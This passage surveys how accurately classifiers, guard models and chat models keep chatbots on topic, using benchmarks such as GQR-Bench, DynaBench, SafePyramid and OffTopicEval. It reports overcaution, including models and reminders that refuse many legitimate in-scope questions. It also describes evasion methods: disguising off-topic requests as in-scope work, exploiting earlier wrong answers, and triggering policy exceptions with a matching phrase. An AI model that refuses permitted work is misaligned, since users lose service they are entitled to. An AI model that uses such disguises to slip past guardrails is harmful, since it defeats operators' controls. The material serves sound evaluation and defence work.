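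The two classes may also differ in style. If GPT-4o tends to write off-topic messages as short commands and on-topic messages as polite questions, a classifier can use that difference without comparing the message with the system prompt. If the same system prompts appear in the training and test pairs, the test doesn't measure accuracy on new chatbots.

Chua and colleagues tested for part of this problem by running the classifiers on new pairs written by other language models. On 326 pairs written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both classifiers again had 0.99 precision and recall. On 29,635 pairs written by Llama 3.1 405B, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder, and precision fell to 0.97 for both. The cross-encoder missed about 6% of off-topic messages instead of 1%, which is still a good result. But these messages also came from a language model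 asked to invent off-topic requests, so they may be easy in the same way.

The classifiers did less well on the harm-labeled collections that Chua and colleagues paired with random system prompts.

| Test set | Measure | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | AUC | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| JailbreakBench | F1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| HarmBench | Recall | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | Recall | 0.78 | 0.97 |
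| Harmful prompts from Singapore | Recall | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The cross-encoder did better than the bi-encoder on the synthetic pairs but worse on all of these sets. JailbreakBench includes harmless prompts, so the bi-encoder's higher AUC there suggests that it ranked the messages better and didn't just flag more of everything.

The JailbreakBench result is hard to interpret as a measure of topic detection, though, because the test may count harmless off-topic requests as acceptable. A perfect topic detector for a tax chatbot would then lose points for flagging a harmless request for a blog post. The recall figures are easier to interpret because nearly all harmful prompts are off-topic for a randomly chosen narrow chatbot. The cross-encoder missed 17% to 26% of these prompts, so its 1% miss rate on synthetic pairs did not carry over to messages from other sources.

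GovTech, the Singapore agency behind the study, has used the detectors internally since September 2024. The published topic tests all use machine-written messages.

### GQR-Bench

A second line of research trains classifiers only on acceptable messages. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) introduced GQR-Bench, a test for systems that send each message to a specialist chatbot or reject it. The three subjects are law, finance and healthcare, each with about 9,600 training questions and 3,000 test questions. The training data includes no examples of messages the classifier should reject, on the grounds that an operator can't anticipate them all.

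Seven other datasets supply 13,457 messages to reject. Five, including one in Danish and one in Slovak, contain toxic, offensive or hateful text. The other two contain harmless off-topic questions, with 2,032 general questions from the web and 128 about machine learning. The benchmark therefore mixes harm and topic labels, and harm has more weight.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of in-scope questions sent to the right subject and the average share of messages rejected across the seven datasets. The table gives the main results and shows the two harmless datasets separately.

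| Detector | In-scope accuracy | Rejected, all seven sets | Rejected, web questions | Rejected, machine learning | Score | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 46.1% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 95.7% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 45.3% | 91.6 | 667 ms |
| WideMLP | 84.5% | 91.3% | 99.2% | 93.8% | 87.7 | 3.6 ms |
| Embeddings with a support vector machine | 99.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 96.9% | 82.9 | 1.5 ms |
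| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 80.1 | 0.09 ms |
| Embedding similarity | 90.0% | 42.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 57.7 | 35 ms |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 99.9% | 19.8% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 33.1 | 3.5 ms |

Šléher and colleagues recommend WideMLP, a simple word-based network, as the best balance of accuracy and speed. Its combined score was 88%, and it was about 17 times faster than Llama 3.1 8B on the same hardware. It beat both large language models on harmless off-topic questions, but it rejected or misdirected 15.5% of legitimate questions, compared with about 4% for the language models.

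The network ignores word order. It stores 1,024 trained numbers for each word, averages them over the message with more weight on rare words, and uses the result to calculate a separate probability for each subject. It rejects the message if

max(p_law, p_finance, p_healthcare) < 0.99.

WideMLP gives each topic a separate probability, so it can give a soup recipe a low probability for law, finance and healthcare. Many classifiers force their probabilities to add up to 1. With only these three topics, such a classifier would have to give the recipe a probability of at least one third for one of them.

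Most of WideMLP's advantage over the other small classifiers seems to come from its strict threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.75 raised in-scope accuracy to 93.7% but cut the share of messages rejected to 73.3%, for a score of 82.3. That score is close to that of fastText, another word-based classifier, and slightly below that of the support vector machine, a standard classifier that here took embeddings as input. Neither used such a strict threshold, so they might have done better with one.

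GQR-Bench has no off-topic messages for tuning, so the evidence that 0.99 works better than 0.75 comes from the test messages. An operator with no off-topic examples wouldn't know which value to choose. Raising the value from 0.75 to 0.99 also lowered in-scope accuracy by about nine percentage points, entirely by rejecting questions the network would otherwise have sent to the right place. An insurer that receives few off-topic messages would find that many wrongful refusals hard to accept.

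Embedding similarity's low overall score of 57.7 comes more from missing harmful messages than from missing off-topic ones. It rejected 96.7% of the web questions but only 20% to 40% of the messages in each toxic or hateful dataset, so the score greatly understates its usefulness to an operator interested only in topics. Llama Guard had the opposite problem, rejecting almost none of the harmless off-topic questions.

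### Why some small models reject so little

BERT is a small language model of the same kind as the one in the Singapore cross-encoder, yet it rejected only a fifth of the messages it should have. Even with a threshold of 0.99, it assigned every machine-learning question to law, finance or healthcare. This is probably because BERT was trained to tell those three subjects apart without seeing any messages that belonged to none of them, whereas half of the Singapore training pairs were off-topic. The two studies differ in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of training data, but model size clearly isn't the main explanation.

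*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* found a milder form of this weakness on CLINC150, a dataset of virtual assistant requests, some of which fall outside the assistant's supported tasks. Fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1% of the unsupported requests, with an F1 of 0.73, while Anthropic's Claude caught 85.6%, with an F1 of 0.85. A simpler word-based classifier caught 36.4%. These figures imply that about 98% of the requests RoBERTa flagged were in fact unsupported, compared with about 84% for Claude. A lower flagging threshold for RoBERTa might have narrowed the gap in recall.

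Word-based classifiers are likely to have more trouble with messages at the edge of a chatbot's scope than GQR-Bench suggests. The benchmark's legal questions use different words from its general web questions, and they all come from one website, which may have a recognizable style. An insurer's acceptable and unwanted messages can share most of their words. For example, "Does my policy cover physiotherapy after a knee operation?" could be acceptable and "Does physiotherapy help after a knee operation?" unwanted. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tested a different kind of detector and found off-topic messages much harder to detect when they came from the same dataset as the acceptable ones and differed only in subject.

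Newer language models have also weakened the case for WideMLP. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmark results for 22 more recent open models. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 96.0, and the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B scored 95.7 with worked examples in its prompt. Both rejected about 95% of web questions and 99% of machine-learning questions, and sent about 95% of legitimate questions to the right subject. WideMLP still rejected slightly more web questions, but it failed on roughly three times as many legitimate ones.

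However, a language model can do worse than a small classifier. In the 2026 test, Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly everything and handled only 18% of legitimate questions correctly, far fewer than WideMLP.

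## How accurate are guard models that read a written policy?

A guard model reads its rules as text, so it needs no examples from the application. The insurer can use one before its chatbot has had any customers, and can change the rules by editing the text.

### From written policy to verdict

A guard model receives the policy and the conversation in a single text. *Llama Guard* describes the four parts of this text for Meta's 2023 model. The first is an instruction that specifies whether to check the user's messages or the chatbot's replies. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories, each with a description of what is and isn't allowed. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the required output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the numbers of any violated categories on the second.

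The model generates its verdict one token at a time, like any other text. Since "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in its vocabulary, the probability of the first token also serves as a score:

score = p("unsafe" | instruction, policy, conversation, output format).

The insurer can compare this score with a threshold, as it would with a small classifier's score. It can also run the model once for each banned topic, with only that topic in the policy, so that each topic gets its own score and threshold.

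A user's message and the chatbot's reply can get different verdicts. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so only the reply is unsafe. With unwanted topics, often only the message is a problem, as when a user makes an off-topic request for knee exercises and the chatbot politely declines.

### Why a list of harms misses harmless topics

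To train this seven-billion-parameter model, Meta's safety testers labeled 13,997 prompts and responses for violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. To make the model pay attention to the policy, Meta removed some categories from the policies in the training examples. Where it removed every category that a message violated, it changed the label to "safe". The same message could therefore have different labels under different policies, which is what a topic detector needs. But every policy in the training data was a selection from the same six harms, so none banned a harmless subject such as soup.

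The model adapted fairly well to other lists of harms. On a test set from OpenAI, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. However, OpenAI's categories are also harms, such as hate, self-harm and violence.

*DynaGuard* uses a test called DynaBench, which includes ordinary business rules such as "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". The researchers gave Llama Guard 3 an extra category for violations of the operator's policy. Its F1 was 13.1% on DynaBench and 84.2% on HarmBench, a test of harmful content. With perfect precision, an F1 of 13.1% would mean catching 7% of violations. WildGuard, another harm detector, had an F1 of 20.9% on DynaBench and 86.0% on HarmBench. Both models were good at detecting harm, but naming a new category in the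 prompt did not make them reliably apply other kinds of rules.

### NVIDIA's topic detector

NVIDIA trained its topic detector, Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control, on conversations containing harmless off-topic messages. It used Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to generate 1,080 conversations with 540 sets of instructions. In each conversation, about four off-topic messages replace on-topic ones. The company then trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to tell the two kinds of message apart.

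The model reads the operator's instructions and the conversation up to the user's latest message. NVIDIA requires the instructions to end with a fixed sentence that tells the model to answer "off-topic" if the message violates any of the conditions and "on-topic" otherwise. The model outputs only this label, without a score. An operator that runs its own copy of the model could probably get a score from the probability of the first output token, as with Llama Guard.

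In an example from NVIDIA, an investor-relations chatbot can discuss a company's finances but must not make predictions. The model labels a question about how a recession might affect the company "off-topic". The insurer needs a similar distinction between questions about medical cover and questions about medicine.

The model's accuracy is hard to judge because its model card lists F1 and accuracy as measures but gives no value for either. The card describes a test set of 20 conversations about banking, for which two dialogue experts wrote 100 off-topic messages. A published result from a test of this size would still leave some uncertainty. If the model caught 90 of the 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be 83% to 94%.

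The card is also inconsistent about the training data. It describes banking as a new domain, absent from both the training and evaluation sets, but lists it among the nine domains on which NVIDIA trained the model, so it is unclear whether the test is out-of-domain. NVIDIA reports "strong generalization" to other domains, again without figures, and recommends thorough testing outside the nine.

Two other published figures are easy to mistake for this model's accuracy. The "NemoGuard" that scored an F1 of 23.7% on DynaBench is a different NVIDIA model, which detects harmful content. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that a first guardrail raised detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%, and further guardrails brought it close to 99%. Those guardrails also covered harmful content and jailbreaks, so the result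 doesn't show how many off-topic messages the topic detector catches.

### Training on many policies

DynaGuard is a family of guard models from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 using language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed its policy or broke it.

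GPT-4o labeled these conversations one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules more reliably than whole policies. DynaGuard must read the whole policy and decide whether the chatbot broke any of its rules. Human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 training conversations, and with 96% in a sample of 25 test conversations.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 examples of harmful and harmless content. Then they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. The test has 543 conversations and uses none of the rules from training. Half its policies have ten rules or more, and the longest has 91.

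The largest DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o Mini and 60.7% for Qwen3 8B before training. The three-point lead over GPT-4o Mini is small for a test of this size, but the 12.4-point gain over Qwen3 is more convincing.

An experiment with the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 suggests that this gain came from training on varied rules. The model's F1 on DynaBench was 26.7% before training and rose only to 33.3% after training on harm data alone. Training on 40,000 DynaBench examples, which cover varied rules, raised it to 75.9%, even without reinforcement learning.

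DynaBench's overall F1 combines results on topic bans and on rules about discounts, returns, tone and brand names. Guard models in the test check the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages. The score therefore shows that a guard model can learn to apply unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't measure how many off-topic messages the model would catch.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested whether training a guard model on staying on topic helps it apply other policies. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harm data, with and without the topic-following dialogues used to train NVIDIA's detector. Adding the dialogues raised the average F1 on custom safety policies from 0.871 to 0.893.

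Nearly all of this gain came from one of the two tests, CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.909. CoSA varies what counts as acceptable by setting, for example by allowing slurs in a game. On the other test, F1 rose only from 0.879 to 0.881, even though two of its four policies ban financial advice and tax advice and so resemble topic bans. The topic dialogues may have taught the model to follow instructions that conflict with its default definition of harm. The study included no test with topic labels, so it doesn't show whether the dialogues made the model better at detecting unwanted topics.

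### Comparison with general models

A general language model can also act as a guard, as in OpenAI's off-topic check. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with a guard model they trained at Capital One. The model, AdaGuard, is based on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. It checks a user's message against a list of policies and returns a verdict for each.

For their main test, Kazemi Rad and colleagues kept 20 categories of content out of the training data. The test has 12,291 examples, which each contain a message and a set of policies (6.6 on average). The table shows the F1 score for detecting whether a message violates any of its policies, and the average time per example on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors.

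| Model | F1 | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, given only a prompt | 88.8 | 3.91 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.55 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on selected policies | 88.2 | 7.45 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, given only a prompt | 85.9 | 17.08 |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.34 |
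| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7 | 0.83 |

Gemma 4 26B had no guardrail training, but it was slightly more accurate than AdaGuard and about twice as fast as AdaGuard with selective reasoning. AdaGuard's main advantage is that it needs much less memory. Gemma needs all 26 billion parameters in memory, although it uses only some of them for each token. Without reasoning, AdaGuard is also faster than Gemma, but loses 2.2 points of F1.

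Training raised the small model's F1 from 74.8 to 80.1 when Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately. So an operator with limited hardware has a reason to use a trained guard, but an operator that can run Gemma 4 26B gains little accuracy from one on this test.

This test mostly covers harmful content. Its categories include hate speech, malware and self-harm, and only a few, such as expert advice and politics, resemble the insurer's bans. Llama Guard 3 did far better on it than on DynaBench, which also suggests that familiarity with harmful content helps a lot. The same automated process generated the training and test policies, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues have not yet tested AdaGuard on policies from a live application.

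GQR-Bench provides better evidence that general models can recognize harmless off-topic messages, since Gemma 3 27B rejected nearly all of them with only a prompt. But the benchmark's scope was just three broad subjects, so the model didn't have to apply detailed rules.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A guard model can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same harm dataset. One learned to give the label directly, and the other learned to reason first from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Reasoning raised the average F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard harm tests and from 0.845 to 0.878 on custom policies. The gain may be larger on custom policies because a model can memorize a fixed list of harms but has to work out how an unfamiliar rule applies.

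The model without reasoning took 0.019 seconds per example on eight A100 processors, and full reasoning took about 0.051 seconds. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the time to about 0.026 seconds but lowered F1 on custom policies to 0.854. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can turn reasoning on or off, which scored 0.855 on custom policies without reasoning and 0.868 with it. Most of the improvement over the label-only model therefore required reasoning at the time of the check, but some came from the training alone.

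Reasoning made less difference to DynaGuard. Its largest model had an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench with reasoning and 72.5% without. On Capital One's test, reasoning nearly tripled DynaGuard's time per example, from 2.34 to 6.73 seconds, and didn't improve its F1.

AdaGuard labels each policy in the list as easy or hard for the current message and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared each reasoned verdict with one the model gave without reasoning. The model received a reward of 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a mistake and a penalty of 1.25 points if it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The reward for a correct verdict was smaller on an easy policy where reasoning wasn't needed. The final model reasoned about roughly a third of the policies, whereas without this part of the training it soon reasoned about all of them.

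By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts for which AdaGuard used it, but changed about 17% from right to wrong. Extra reasoning can lower accuracy overall. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads a policy and reasons about it, scored 86.7 at low effort and 77.7 at high effort, while its average time rose from 8 to 63 seconds. The insurer could sensibly start without reasoning and use it only for rules on which the guard often makes mistakes.

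### Long policies and exceptions

The insurer's ban on medical advice comes with an exception, because customers may ask which treatments their policy covers. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models handle rules like this. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including specialized advice, fraud, privacy and sexual content. Each conversation comes with policies at three levels of difficulty:

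- **Level 0** has about 16 independent rules. Some are related to the conversation but don't apply to what the chatbot did.
- **Level 1** adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make it stricter, for a total of about 29 rules.
- **Level 2** rewrites the policy with invented concepts and terms, so the model has to learn their meaning from the text. It has about 33 rules.

Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level. The three models that hadn't written a policy then worked through a checklist for every rule, cited evidence from the conversation and decided the label by majority vote. Human experts reviewed random samples in two rounds, agreed with the models over 90% of the time, and removed cases with ambiguous or disputed labels. Some wrong labels probably remain. Each case has so many rules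 that if 1% of labels were wrong, about 15% of the level 0 cases would contain at least one error.

The table shows how often models named every rule the chatbot broke and no others. Some models read the full policy at once, while others judged one rule at a time, along with any relevant exceptions and conditions.

| Model | Policy input | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
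| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A model must judge all 16 rules correctly to score here, so these results understate its accuracy for an operator that only needs to know whether a message is allowed. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right with probability p¹⁶. GPT-5.5's 54.0% at level 0 then corresponds to about 96% accuracy per rule, and DynaGuard's 6.5% to about 84%.

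The drop at level 1 is more worrying for the insurer. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model almost never found the exact set when it had to connect rules with their exceptions itself, but it did far better when someone had already connected them. The insurer could do this once for its own policy by writing "Do not give medical advice" and the exception for questions about cover as a single rule. Checking each rule separately would take more computation, since a policy with 29 rules would need 29 checks per conversation.

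At level 0, most mistakes involved rules that the conversation clearly followed or broke. Zhang and colleagues found that models often based their judgments on a keyword, regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker had agreed with it. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a statement that the chatbot had rejected as the chatbot's own view. An insurance chatbot that explains why it can't recommend a treatment might trigger a false positive in the same way.

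At level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation showed it didn't apply. A customer who mentions a claim and then asks for a diagnosis could get past the insurer's ban this way. At level 2, more of the mistakes involved conditional rules. The invented terms make this level harder than most real policies, but an insurer's internal product names and definitions could cause similar mistakes.

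### Does a policy reader remove the need for fine-tuning?

Relying on a policy reader makes the most sense when the rules change often or the operator has no labeled messages. If the insurer starts selling pet insurance, it can add questions about veterinary bills to the allowed subjects the same day. A classifier trained on the old rules might keep rejecting those questions until the insurer retrained it. DynaGuard and AdaGuard show that a guard can apply rules that were not in its training data, and a large general model may not need guardrail training.

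Fine-tuning works better when the boundary is hard to put into words. The insurer may find it easier to label a hundred borderline questions about physiotherapy than to write a rule that settles them all. The guard model's prompt can include a few of these as examples, but a long prompt takes longer to process, and SafePyramid suggests that models handle complicated policies poorly. Local training data can matter more than model size. On Lakara and colleagues' off-topic queries, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters had a macro F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 with only a prompt.

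An operator can also fine-tune the guard model. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat's toxicity labels, and with only 20% of the training data it matched an ordinary Llama 2 model of the same size that Meta had trained on all of it. Learning one policy made it easier to learn another, although both concerned harm. If the same holds for topics, the insurer could launch with a written policy, label the messages that its guard gets wrong, and later fine-tune the guard with far fewer examples than it would need to train a model from scratch.

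## How accurate is the chat model itself, with and without an adapter?

The insurer may not need a separate detector. It can describe the chatbot's job in the system prompt and rely on the chat model to refuse everything else. If the model refuses too little or too much, the insurer can train it with LoRA, either to write better refusals or to work as a detector between replies.

### Chat models with only a system prompt

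OffTopicEval tests how well chat models keep to a scope, so its labels mark topics, not harm. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 chatbots, including one that books medical appointments and one that helps bank customers. In English, each chatbot receives three kinds of question:

- **In-scope questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each chatbot, and three people checked them. Lei and colleagues replaced any question that the three did not all consider in scope.
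- **Exam questions.** These are 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection that covers many academic subjects. Every chatbot gets the same ones and should refuse them all.
- **Disguised questions.** A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrote each exam question to look like part of the chatbot's job. For example, a request to convert a mixed number into an improper fraction became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

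A second language model compared the disguised questions with the originals and found the same core content in 98.6% of them.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions answered, A, and the average refusal rate, R:

score = 2 · A · R / (A + R), where R = (R_exam + R_disguised) / 2.

The table shows English results for some of the models.

| Model | In-scope answered | Exam questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
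|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.0 |
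| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

The top two models have almost the same score but would treat the insurer's customers differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 55 of the 1,050 in-scope questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused two. At those rates, Gemini would turn away about 510 of the insurer's 9,800 acceptable messages a week, and Claude about 19. Claude would answer about 10 of the 200 off-topic messages, while Gemini would answer almost none. Claude's true refusal rate is uncertain because it refused so few questions, but the top of the 95% confidence interval is only 0.7%, or about 68 messages a week.

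Disguised questions count for half of the refusal rate, so the score is a poor guide for a chatbot whose users don't try to get around its rules. A model that answered every in-scope question, refused every plain exam question and answered every disguised one would score only 67. Qwen3 235B comes close to this, and the insurer might be quite happy with it. But the disguises worked well on most of the open models. Across the 12 in the main comparison, the average refusal rate fell from 70% for plain exam questions to 26% for disguised ones.

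OffTopicEval doesn't measure how often a chat model would answer an innocent question just outside its scope, such as when a customer asks about a knee operation and then about exercises. Its exam questions are far from any chatbot's job, and its disguised questions are designed to mislead.

Refusal rates also varied by language. Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% of the exam questions in English but only 55% in both Chinese and Hindi. It refused somewhat more of the disguised questions in Chinese (8%) and Hindi (20%) than in English, perhaps because the disguises were less convincing in translation.

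Models that can write out their reasoning before answering did not reliably do better. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, five refused fewer exam questions, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 97% to 38%. But the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 82% to almost 100%, and from 24% to 93% on disguised questions. On average, the models did worse with reasoning. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more chances to justify answering, but that can't be the whole explanation, given how much two of the models improved.

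Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have the three highest scores in the table, but their developers have since replaced all three. *PVDetector* (2026) later tested small open models that were already old, and its results suggest that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Each chatbot had to begin its reply with "[Yes]" if it chose to answer and "[No]" if it refused. In two roles, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of MMLU questions, compared with 25% in OffTopicEval, and still answered at least 98% of in-scope questions. Having to decide before answering may have helped, but the two tests also used different chatbot roles and selections of questions. The same model refused only 83% to 84% of messages from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so MMLU's exam questions are probably easier to recognise as off-topic than the requests people usually make.

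### One wrong answer leads to others

A chat model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own mistakes. Lei and colleagues tested how this affects a chatbot for human-resources questions. They sent each model a disguised question that it was likely to answer, then a new off-topic question.

Llama 3.3 70B refused 99.6% of exam questions in this role, but only 53% after one wrong answer. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of exam questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. The experiment covered only one chatbot. A separate classifier that reads only the user's latest message would not have this weakness, but it would miss the context from earlier messages.

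### Reminders and steering

An operator can try to improve refusals by adding a reminder after each user message. Lei and colleagues tried one reminder to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. They also tried one to rewrite the question in its simplest form before responding, which should remove any wording that disguises it.

| Model and reminder | In-scope answered | Exam questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
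|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no reminder | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, focus on the system prompt | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simplify the question | 91.4% | 96.5% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5, no reminder | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5, focus on the system prompt | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5, simplify the question | 98.4% | 98.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reminder | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
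| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, focus on the system prompt | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |

A one-sentence reminder almost fixed Llama 3.3 70B's handling of off-topic messages, and lowered the share of in-scope questions it answered by only 1.3 percentage points. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of legitimate questions. In Chinese, it cut the share of in-scope questions that Mistral 24B answered from 75% to 30%. A reminder is easy to try, but the insurer would have to test it on its own model and languages, with both acceptable and off-topic messages.

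An operator with access to the chat model's weights can also steer it by adding a fixed list of numbers to its hidden states as it writes. Lei and colleagues calculated this list from the difference between a chatbot's hidden states under its normal system prompt and under one that told it to refuse in-scope questions and accept others. In small tests on two chatbots, steering raised the overall score by 3 to 17 points, but the best layer and strength varied. *EnSToM* (2025) describes adjusting the strength according to the model's uncertainty about each input.

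### Training the chat model to refuse

CantTalkAboutThis, the dataset from 2024 behind NVIDIA's topic detector, was originally meant for training chat models to stay on topic. Sreedhar and colleagues built it in stages:

1. A language model invented 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, including banking, insurance and health.
2. It wrote a detailed system prompt for each scenario.
3. It wrote two complete conversations that followed each system prompt, making 1,080 in total.
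4. For each conversation, it wrote five off-topic messages and chose where to insert them.

Sreedhar and colleagues made two versions of the training data, one with GPT-4 Turbo and one with Mixtral. In both, the chatbot answers every off-topic message with "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario." They used LoRA with a rank of 32 to train NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter chat model on each version. They then tested the models on banking conversations, a domain they had kept out of training.

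The table shows how well models refused off-topic messages. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the messages in the synthetic test. The human test used the same 100 expert-written messages as the banking test for NVIDIA's topic detector.

| Model | Synthetic recall | Synthetic F1 | Human recall | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 43B before training | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
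| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's data | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B before training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral's data | – | – | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Training on about a thousand synthetic conversations made a model that had answered nearly all off-topic messages refuse most of them, including those written by people. The model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's data missed less than 1% of the synthetic off-topic messages but 25% of the human-written ones, so the synthetic test greatly overstated its accuracy.

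Sreedhar and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the human messages by the kind of rule they broke. They found that half broke rules about the conversation's flow or tone rather than its subject, compared with 29% in the synthetic test. Part of the fall in recall may therefore come from messages that the insurer wouldn't consider off-topic.

In the human test, the 43-billion-parameter model had higher F1 scores when trained on Mixtral's data than when trained on GPT-4 Turbo's. The insurer might still prefer the version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's data, because it wrongly refused only 0.5% of on-topic messages, compared with 3.3% for the version trained on Mixtral's. If 2% of messages were off-topic, about 75% of the GPT-4 Turbo-trained version's refusals would be correct, compared with 37% for the Mixtral-trained version.

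Sreedhar and colleagues decided whether a model had refused by searching its reply for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", without using a separate judge. The system prompt told every model to use the standard refusal, but only the fine-tuned models had been trained on it. A general model that politely steered the customer back to banking in its own words would have counted as failing, so the figures may overstate the benefit of training.

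Phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found with newer models. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, but language-model judges counted only 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

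The CantTalkAboutThis preprint also appears to contain a misprint. It lists an F1 of 0.944 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the synthetic test, but the listed precision of 0.874 and recall of 0.816 give an F1 of 0.844.

Training of this kind affects all the chatbot's replies, because the LoRA adapter stays on while the model writes. This doesn't necessarily make the replies worse. Adding the topic conversations to another NVIDIA model's training data raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10. Still, an operator that fine-tunes its chat model to refuse unwanted topics has to test the whole chatbot again, not just its refusals.

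### LoRA-Guard's two paths

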